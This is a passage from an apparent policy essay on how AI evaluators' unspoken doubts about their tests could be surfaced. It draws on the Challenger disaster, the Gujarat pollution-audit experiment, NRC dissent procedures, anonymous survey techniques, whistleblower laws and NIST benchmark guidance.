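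Later research on disease models partly supports MacKenzie. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) drew on 24 interviews with scientists, officials and other users of models, and on documents about the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain. The government had used models to justify killing animals on farms next to infected ones. One modeller said, "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start." One user of model results did not think much about their uncertainty, and assumed that "some sort of scientists have done some verification of it".

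The documents expressed different levels of confidence in the modelling to different readers. In one scientific paper, modellers wrote that their model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. The next year, one of them co-wrote a report warning a government department that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that the predictions had closely matched the epidemic. But a later review found that new infections had peaked between 19 and 21 March, before the wider cull began, so the cull could not have caused the initial decline.

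Christley and colleagues found a pattern similar to the curve but did not test it, since they did not measure anyone's confidence and some of their interviews barely touched on models. They also cite the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's study of climate modellers, which found that people who build models are not necessarily critical of them. Duede and Evans give a reason to expect this in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024). As scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, they become more certain of each other's findings, while a genuinely independent replication becomes less likely. A close-knit evaluation team could therefore be too sure of its own test.

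Agreement between tests can mislead regulators in the same way. One disease modeller warned that competing models might "all share the same inaccuracy". In the example of 1,000 AI models, a second test that also catches half of the dangerous ones would reduce the number missed from 50 to 25 if the two tests fail independently. If both tests miss the same models, the second would catch none of the 50.

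Nobody appears to have asked AI evaluators and regulators how much they trust the same test, so applying the certainty trough to AI oversight is only a reasonable guess. The trough also can't fully explain overconfidence, because analysts encourage it. The economist Charles Manski has complained of "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, where exact predictions are routine and statements of uncertainty are rare. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes one kind, "wishful extrapolation", which is the use of untenable assumptions to extend a result beyond the data. A company does this if it treats a low score on a chemistry exam as proof that its model couldn't help someone make a weapon.

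### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had worried about the joint for years.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

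The engineers disagreed among themselves too. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, those at the company that made the engines estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing at least one in that many flights would have been about 0.13%.

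Feynman suggested two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, which would be close to preference falsification. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the number because they communicated so badly with their engineers, which would fit the certainty trough.

The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* traces how warnings about the shuttle's O-rings failed to reach senior managers. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as parts with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after an O-ring had eroded in flight, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Managers at the two levels above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Thiokol, which made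 the boosters, certified them as ready to fly without mentioning the O-ring problem, and the commission found no mention of it in several inches of readiness paperwork.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers knew of no flight on which the O-rings had been colder than 53°F (12°C), and they recommended waiting for at least that temperature. A senior Marshall official said he was appalled at the recommendation. Thiokol's staff left the conference call to talk privately, and one of the company's executives told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until it was clear nobody was listening.

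Thiokol's managers returned to the call and recommended launching. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Lund later explained that the company normally had to show that the shuttle was ready, but that evening it had felt obliged to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

The warning got weaker each time someone passed it on. Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. By the next morning, Marshall's director had heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the engineers and managers had resolved it. The launch director and three other senior officials told the Rogers Commission that they had heard nothing about Thiokol's objections. The commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely to go ahead if the decision makers had known all the facts.

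*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's own history of the Marshall center, disputes this account. It argues that Marshall's managers had studied the joints, sincerely concluded that they were safe, and told their superiors so. But it also reports that two Marshall engineers called for a redesign in 1978 to prevent "catastrophic failure", and that their managers kept the design because test firings had gone well. Better communication would not have prevented that decision, because some managers had already heard the doubts and rejected them.

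The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the damaged O-rings looked less alarming then than they do now because something unexpected happened to many parts of the shuttle on every mission, so anomalies seemed normal. Feynman was less forgiving of the officials, who claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion was only a third as deep as it had been when a ring failed in an experiment. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so he thought any erosion was a sign that the design had failed.

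### Where the comparison with AI fails

Thiokol's engineers said that a particular shuttle should not fly on a particular morning. Most AI practitioners who express doubts in interviews make a weaker claim, that a test doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. Someone can believe this and still think the product is safe.

The shuttle engineers also had better evidence than AI evaluators do. They had examined soot and damaged rings from earlier flights, and NASA's range safety officer had a record of 121 failures in almost 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets. No similar record exists for AI catastrophes, so an evaluator who estimated the risk of one at 1 in 100 would mostly be guessing.

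Everyone could see that Challenger had failed, and investigators found the cause within months. If a hiring system rejects good candidates or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm may be spread across thousands of people who never learn of it. AI companies can therefore keep trusting a bad test for longer than NASA could. But unlike a shuttle crew, they can often correct a mistake after launch by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, unless people have already downloaded it.

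Challenger is also an unusual case, remembered because it ended in disaster. Engineers had worried about the O-rings before many flights that landed safely, and in any industry, most launches that go well despite a warning are never studied. One disaster can show that leaving out a doubt can be fatal, but not how often it is.

### Demonstrated and plausible harm

To show that a hidden doubt caused harm, an investigator needs evidence that someone held the doubt before the decision, that the decision-makers did not know about it, and that they would have chosen differently if they had. The Rogers Commission had documents and testimony on all three points. No public investigation appears to have established them for the release of an AI system.

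In AI, people have demonstrated only that users received poor information. Companies compared models using SWE-bench Verified even though many of its tasks were unfair. People who looked up Llama 4 on LM Arena saw the ranking of a version they could not download. These cases may have wasted money and effort, but there is no evidence that a concealed doubt in either one led a company to release a dangerous model. Employers may also have unfairly rejected job applicants after relying on a bias audit that its auditor distrusted, but nobody has traced such a case.

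A company could plausibly release a dangerous model, or a regulator fail to stop one, because an evaluator's doubt never reached the person who decided. The potential harm is serious enough that waiting for proof would be unwise. But the risk is smaller if decision-makers already discount the tests. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that he had never seen a benchmark decide a launch. The decision-makers in those launches would have lost little by not hearing an evaluator's doubts about a benchmark. The risk is greatest where a test result directly determines what safeguards a company must use.

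### Using doubt to dismiss real danger

Publishing doubts can also do harm, because people can use them selectively. In a 2008 interview with New Scientist, the statistician Leonard Smith said the UN climate panel had acknowledged in its latest report that the range of its models' simulations was too narrow. He was glad the panel had included this important qualification, but it was on page 797. The qualification meant that warming could be greater or less than the models suggested. Someone who wanted to delay action could quote it as an admission that the models were unreliable and leave out the possibility that they underestimated warming. Smith listed politically or financially motivated naysayers among the dangers to climate science.

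A doubt can also be accurate without supporting the conclusion people draw from it. When Goldwater attacked the reliability of American missiles, 137 of 199 Atlas test firings had succeeded, or about 69%, according to Time's *The Missile Gap*. The Pentagon replied that this left out its practice of aiming more than one weapon at many targets. If each missile has a 69% chance of working, the chance that at least one of two will work is about 90%, provided they fail independently. A shared fault in their guidance would make the Pentagon's answer much weaker.

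An AI company could misuse a doubt in a similar way. In the example of 1,000 models, 90 of the 900 safe ones fail the test. If 90 of the 100 dangerous ones also fail, half of the 180 failing models are dangerous. If only 50 do, as the evaluators believe, 50 of the 140 failing models are dangerous, or 36%. A company whose model failed could truthfully announce that the evaluators think the test misses half of all dangerous models. But the failure would still raise the chance that its model is dangerous from 10% to 36%.

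The company would have a better argument if evaluators thought the test failed too many safe models. If 10% of all models were dangerous, and the test failed half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones, 10% of the failed models would be dangerous too, so the result would be worthless. An evaluator who writes only that a test is "unreliable" doesn't say which error it makes, so readers can assume whichever one suits them.

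A developer could also cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues to dismiss an alarming score on a written biology test, without mentioning that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

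## How can doubts be collected without exposing the people who hold them?

A regulator can allow for an evaluator's doubts only if the evaluator tells someone about them. An anonymous survey is the obvious way to ask, but it can still expose people because AI evaluation is a small profession. Suppose a survey of 300 evaluators also asks for their type of organisation (ten options), role (three options) and experience (four bands). There are 120 possible combinations, with an average of 2.5 people in each, so a manager who saw the answers could often work out who gave them. Evaluators also gain nothing from answering candidly.

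In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people misreport a sensitive matter only when four conditions hold: they have someone in mind, such as an employer; they think that person could learn or guess their answer; they think that person prefers a particular answer; and they expect to be harmed if they don't give it. An evaluator whose employer publishes the test could easily meet all four. Survey researchers can do little about what employers want, but they can make individual answers much harder to infer.

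### Letting a die decide

In *randomised response*, which the researcher Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. Suppose a survey asks 300 evaluators whether they signed a report in the past year whose main conclusion they doubted. Each one privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else tells the truth. If 120 of them did sign such a report, the expected answers are:

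| | Say yes | Say no |
|---|---|---|
| 120 who signed a report they doubted | 100 | 20 |
| 180 who did not | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 130 | 170 |

The researcher sees only the totals. About 50 people said yes because of their die roll, so the other 80 yes answers came from the roughly 200 people who answered truthfully, which gives the correct share of 40%.

An employer who saw one person's yes could not be certain that the person had signed a report they doubted, but the probability would rise from 40% to 77%, because 100 of the 130 people who said yes had signed one. Making the die force more answers would protect people better but make the estimate less precise. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) warns that common designs can have too little statistical power or put privacy at too much risk.

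Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues used the method in a survey completed by 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands (*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, 2022). They estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, with a 95% interval of 2.9% to 5.7%. Because the method is slow, they used it only for their two most sensitive questions, on fabrication and falsification. They also had a polling company send the invitations, so they never handled respondents' email addresses. With 300 respondents, the same design would have had a margin of error of almost 7 points, too large to distinguish 4.3% from zero.

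It is unclear whether randomised response makes people more honest. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and had them play one of two dice games in which they could win $2 by lying about the result. The researchers then asked the players whether they had been honest, and compared the answers with the amount of cheating, which they had recorded in one game and estimated from the laws of chance in the other. Forced answers, as in the example above, produced no more honesty than a direct question.

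Another version, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one and asks only whether the two answers are the same. It did reduce false denials, but it also made some honest players look like cheats. Random clicking could cause this, because people who answer at random count, on average, as if half of them had cheated.

Randomised response might help evaluators more than it helped these players, who had no employer to fear, but evaluators would have to trust it. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample survey on sensitive topics*, found that people understood forced response better than another version of the method but had little trust in either. *The analysis of randomized response “ever” and “last year” questions* describes a Dutch survey about steroids in which elite athletes rolled digital dice on the survey's own screen. People who test software for a living may suspect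 such a survey of recording the roll, so they should use a real die.

### Counting statements instead of answering them

A *list experiment* hides each person's answer in a total. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees several harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them. The difference between the groups' averages is the estimated share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

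Blair, Coppock and Moor describe a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. The four harmless statements covered matters such as campaign posters and newspapers, and a fifth was about voting for someone in return for money. The published counts average 1.73 without the fifth statement and 1.96 with it, so about 23% of people had apparently sold their vote, clearly more than admitted it when asked directly.

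Eight people in the second group reported that all five statements applied to them, which revealed their secret. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) identifies this as a general flaw in the design. Researchers can reduce the risk by including a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

The harmless statements also add a lot of random variation, and only half of the respondents see the sensitive one. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The table applies their averages, and the die from the earlier example, to a random sample of 300 evaluators in which 40% have the doubt.

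| Method | Margin of error with 300 people | People needed to match a direct question to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±5.5 points | 300 |
| Forced response with a die | ±8.4 points | 690 |
| Two list experiments per person | ±15 points | 2,100 |
| One list experiment | ±21 points | 4,200 |

*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) shows how to make a list experiment's estimate more precise by also asking people directly. However, anyone who answers yes to the direct question gives up the secrecy the list provided.

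A direct question gives a more precise estimate than a list experiment, but that precision is useless if most people lie, so the choice between them depends on how misleading the direct answers would be. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a direct question to 1,000 people has to be wrong by more than 5.6 percentage points before a list experiment becomes the better choice. For 300 people, the same formula gives about 10 points.

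Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the direct questions were typically biased by less than 10 points. But people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average. Zhou (2019) reports a larger error in Mississippi, where a direct question about a 2011 ballot measure underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points. Evaluators who fear losing their jobs might distort their answers this much, but academics who already criticise benchmarks in print have little reason to.

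### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Hiding people's answers reduces the risk of honesty but does not reward it. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scoring method that does, called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than people predicted:

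score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 88% agreed that their field focuses too much on benchmarks, while the average prediction of that share was 65%. Agreeing would therefore have scored about ln(0.88/0.65) = 0.30, and disagreeing about ln(0.12/0.35) = −1.07. These calculations use the arithmetic mean of the predictions because the survey did not publish the geometric mean. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so the exact score for agreeing would have been at least 0.30.

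It may seem that people could do well by guessing which answer is popular. The method works because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. Suppose evaluators know that either 80% or 40% of their profession doubts a certain test, and at first consider both equally likely. A doubter's own opinion is evidence for the higher figure, so she now gives it a probability of two-thirds and predicts that 67% of her colleagues doubt the test. Someone who trusts the test gives the higher figure a probability of only one-quarter, and predicts 50%. If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are:

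| Answer | If 80% doubt the test | If 40% doubt the test |
|---|---|---|
| "I doubt it" | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| "I trust it" | −0.59 | 0.34 |

The doubter expects an average score of 0.05 if she tells the truth and −0.28 if she lies. The person who trusts the test expects 0.11 from the truth and −0.19 from a lie. Both expect to score higher by being honest, although neither knows what most people think. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so people also have a reason to predict carefully.

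The reward disappears if everyone already knows the result. If all respondents know that 88% of their colleagues agree, they will all predict 88%, and both answers will score zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec himself identified this limit. Publishing a survey of evaluators' doubts would therefore make the method less useful next time.

Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports the objection that some dishonest strategies pay at least as well when everybody follows them. For example, if all doubters claimed to trust the test, all the others claimed to doubt it, and everyone predicted accordingly, they would earn the same scores as if they had all been honest. A whole profession is unlikely to coordinate on this. A more practical problem is that a small payment for honesty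 can't compensate someone who expects to lose their job, so researchers still have to protect people's identities.

### A survey of psychologists' bad habits

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey that used the truth serum to ask psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded, though a third of those did not finish. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people according to their scores. Instead, they told one group that they would donate to a charity each respondent chose, and that the amount would depend on how truthful the respondent's answers were. They also gave this group a link to Prelec's paper. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

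| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the middle two of these differences were statistically significant after an adjustment for testing ten practices. The increase tended to be larger for practices people found harder to defend, as one would expect if shame had kept some respondents quiet. But John and her colleagues also explicitly asked the truth-serum group to be honest, so they could not separate the effect of that request from the effect of the donation.

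About 35% of survey respondents said they had doubted the integrity of their own research at least once. Their doubts are much like an evaluator's private doubts, although respondents were not asked whether they had told anyone.

John and her colleagues also asked respondents to estimate what share of psychologists had used each practice, and what share of those would admit it. If 20% of people admit something and respondents think only half of those who have done it would admit it, the implied figure is 40%. They averaged estimates of this kind with the admission rates and concluded that about 9% of psychologists had falsified data.

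Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that such conclusions were much too strong. Some questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher might leave out a measure because it was irrelevant, or because an editor wanted a shorter paper, and would still have to answer yes. The survey also asked whether people had ever used a practice, which doesn't show how often they use it.

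Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 German psychologists more specific questions, and also asked how often they had used each practice. Forty-seven percent had claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result, but across the whole sample this happened in only about 10% of findings. Fiedler and Schwarz also doubted that people can estimate their colleagues' behaviour. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how common the practices were across all tests of hypotheses. The students' estimates should have been much lower than the share of researchers who had ever used the practices, but they were almost the same as the admission rates in the American survey.

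This criticism seriously weakens the 9% estimate, which relied partly on such guesses. It weakens the comparison in the table less, because both groups answered the same ambiguous questions and people were assigned to them at random. Surveys of evaluators would have the same wording problem. Almost any experienced evaluator could truthfully say they had once doubted a test, so a useful survey would ask about a fixed period and a specific kind of report.

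### Betting on which results will hold up

A prediction market collects opinions by letting people bet on them. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat. Each trader received $100 to buy and sell contracts that paid $1 if a study's main result held up and nothing if it didn't. A price of 30 cents meant, roughly, that traders saw a 30% chance of success. The first set of markets had 47 active traders and the second had 45.

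The average final price was 55 cents, so psychologists in the market expected almost half of the results to fail. They were still too optimistic, as only 16 of the 41 replications completed in time succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The traders' average answers to a survey beforehand were right 58% of the time.

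The traders may not have needed much private knowledge to do this well. *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021), a critique published by Replication Index, tested a simple rule that predicted success whenever the original p-value was below 0.005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such strong data. The rule got 26 of the same 41 right, only three fewer than the markets.

AI evaluators could bet on any doubt that someone will later check. Before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, for example, evaluators could have traded a contract that paid $1 if reviewers found serious faults in more than 10% of its tasks. Users could have inferred from a price of 70 cents that Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10% was probably too low. Dreber and colleagues suggest saving money by running markets on many studies and then repeating a few chosen at random. Organisers could do the same with benchmarks.

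A prediction market can't settle whether a benchmark measures reasoning, because no agreed result would decide who gets paid. The people with the best information might also have to stay out. Dreber and colleagues did not let researchers bet on replications they were carrying out. An evaluator who traded on unpublished test results could break a confidentiality agreement, and an employer with access to the trading records could see who had bet against its test.

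### A few hundred evaluators

The best way to collect most doubts is probably to have an outside organisation ask about them directly in an anonymous survey that collects very little information about respondents' jobs. Many evaluators already criticise benchmarks openly, so they have little reason to lie about those criticisms in a survey. A list experiment would be far too imprecise for a group this small.

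Randomised response makes more sense for one or two questions whose answers could get someone fired, such as whether they signed a report they doubted. Even if all 300 evaluators in a profession took part, the randomness of the die alone would leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is tolerable if the true figure is 40% but not if it is 4%. With only 16 people, the number of technical staff in Anthropic's survey, the margin would be about 27 points, so the method can't both protect people within a single team and produce a useful figure.

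Whether or not the survey pays people for honesty, it should also ask them to predict their colleagues' answers, so that it can detect pluralistic ignorance. These predictions reveal little about the people who make them. The 2022 survey of language researchers collected such predictions but did not use them to reward honesty. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses the truth serum to train language models to flatter users less, not to survey the people who test them.

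If such a survey found that 40% of evaluators had signed a report they doubted, a regulator would have good reason to ask more questions but would not know which reports to ask about. Asking respondents to name the report could identify the people who wrote it.

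## Which rules bring doubts into published reports?

A regulator can use a confidential survey to learn how many evaluators doubt their reports, but readers need those doubts to appear in the reports. Rules can change who pays the evaluator, who may speak, what a report must contain or who checks it, and these changes address different causes of silence.

### Paying pollution auditors from a central fund

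*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting factories had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and people at the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the readings, so some were probably not taking them.

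The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying their auditors about 24,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

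Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. The approximate results for all pollutants were:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The old system's figures for airborne particles were particularly inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

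About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

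Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Gujarat later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the research.

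New York's bias audits are the closest match in AI to the experiment. The city could assign auditors, pay them from a fund and recheck some of their data. Rechecking would catch an auditor who had guessed applicants' race from their names. The experiment is a poorer model for tests of dangerous capabilities. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a second evaluator who repeats a chemistry exam will get roughly the same score whether or not the exam measures the right thing.

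Random rechecks also work best when each auditor writes many reports. If someone falsifies 15 reports and inspectors recheck 20% of all reports at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 96%. If someone falsifies only two, the chance is 36%. Because there are so few reports on frontier models, a regulator could recheck them all, though it might struggle to find enough qualified people who had not worked on the original tests.

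Gujarat's regulator could also punish offenders severely. About 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. The regulator was likely to act on honest reports, which gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. New York City has rarely given employers a similar reason.

### A procedure for disagreeing with a regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power stations, has formal procedures for staff who disagree with its technical judgements. If a document is still a draft, a reviewer can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Under an NRC directive, contractors can file one too. The dissenter can dispute an established practice on a technical, legal or policy matter without alleging danger or lawbreaking.

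At the NRC, a panel that did not make the original decision examines the differing opinion, and a senior manager then answers it in writing. The employee can appeal and ask the agency to publish the record. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the procedure to argue that the agency was not holding the plant to the earthquake standards in its licence. The NRC rejected his opinion and his appeal, and the plant kept running, but readers can examine his argument and the agency's reply.

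People seem to use these procedures rarely. The scale on an NRC chart of non-concurrences filed each year from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25, and the agency had thousands of employees. Staff may usually have settled disagreements informally, since they can also raise issues with supervisors and colleagues, as Lochbaum (2015) notes in *Chillin' at the NRC*. But some may have stayed silent out of fear, and the number of filings doesn't show how many people wanted to file.

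The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the procedure to examine whether it resolved concerns, whether it worked quickly enough and whether it led to retaliation. A later NRC project collected staff complaints about the procedures and recommended changes to address the most common ones. Another concern is that dissent takes up too much time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommends that the agency hear differing views without using disproportionate resources.

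An AI developer could copy the NRC's non-concurrence procedure fairly easily. Before the company published a system card, anyone who had worked on the tests could file a short objection, and the company would publish the objection with its answer. This would suit an evaluator who thinks the model is safe but the test is poor. However, the NRC is a public body and does not sell the power stations it inspects. A company that sells the model it tests would have a stronger motive to discourage objections, so an outside body should probably receive copies.

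### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws were written mainly to protect people from punishment for reporting danger or lawbreaking, so they may not protect an evaluator who merely thinks a test is uninformative.

| | Status | Contractors | When a doubt about a test could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Generally not covered | If it reveals a breach of the law, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or in some cases a serious danger |
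| US federal bill | Proposed | Covered | If it reveals a breach of federal law, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| European Union | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Covered | If it reveals a breach of the Act, including inadequate model evaluation |

In California, any employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this lets employees for the first time correct companies' misleading statements about their safety frameworks, though only by telling officials. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion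 in damage.

Suppose the evaluator who doubts the chemistry exam believes the model is harmless, so she has no danger to report. She might report the company's use of the score as misleading, but the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If her managers sincerely trust the exam, they may not have broken the law. She would still be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe they had broken it, but she would have to judge that legal question before she spoke.

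California's AI safety law requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the board. The law does not protect outside testing firms from retaliation. Early drafts were broader, and lawmakers also removed a third-party auditing requirement, according to the San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

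A US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Someone who lost a job for making a protected report could get it back, with double the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, which would limit the use of non-disparagement terms like those OpenAI once imposed. Twenty-two groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill, but the unofficial tracker wtfvote.us (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to that committee in May 2025.

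European law may suit doubts about methods better. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". An evaluator who reasonably believes that a test falls well short of this can report a breach without having to show that the model is dangerous. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. But the directive depends on the laws of EU countries, and the largest American developers employ most of their evaluators elsewhere.

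All of these laws mainly direct doubts to a manager or an official. The published report may stay unchanged unless the official makes the company correct it.

### What NIST asks evaluators to write

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff who run tests. The guidance advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn, choose a suitable benchmark, run the test carefully, and then analyse and report the results.

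The last stage matters most for private doubts. The draft recommends that evaluators estimate statistical uncertainty, share details of the test and make "qualified claims" about what the results support. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. An evaluator who followed this advice would have a natural place to write that a chemistry exam is weak evidence of laboratory skill.

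An evaluator could also follow the statistical advice and still leave that doubt out. If a model answers 40% of 400 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. Readers can use that margin to judge how precisely the exam measured the model's ability to answer such questions, but not whether the questions were the right ones.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) identifies another omission. The researchers tested 14 frontier models, running each task five times, and found that the same AI agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and an agent with a 70% chance of completing any task both have an accuracy of 70%, but the second would complete only about 17% of tasks five times in a row (0.7^5). The researchers want evaluators to report such differences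 and to stop presenting a single run as proof that an agent is reliable.

NIST's draft will have limited effect if the people who write launch announcements leave out the qualifications. International guidance has a similar gap. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated tests that does not cover how to interpret results. That month NIST issued draft templates for public documents about AI, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026). Such templates could give evaluators a specific place to state their doubts.

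### Confidence, dissent and expiry dates

Evaluators could usefully add a short statement beside every score that a company uses to justify a release. They would say what they conclude from the score, how confident they are, what result would have changed their minds, and whether anyone responsible for the test disagrees. For the chemistry exam, they might write, "We have low confidence that this result rules out help to an amateur, because the exam does not test laboratory skills. One of the four evaluators would not use it as evidence of safety."

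US intelligence agencies already print dissents in some of their joint assessments. In the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version left out this dissent. An AI developer could likewise print a disagreement about a score in a 200-page card and omit it from the summary. A rule on dissent should therefore cover every document in which the company uses the score.

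Benchmarks could also have expiry dates. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed already sets them for his datasets. After a benchmark expired, anyone who wanted to keep reporting scores on it would have to explain why it was still useful, so people who doubted it would no longer have to raise the issue themselves.

A fixed date alone, such as a two-year limit, would often come too late. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than a year after making it. A better rule would require a review whenever models approach the maximum score or reviewers find a certain share of faulty questions, and would set a final date as well. Knowing that date in advance would also help rival laboratories switch together.

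### Critical audit matters

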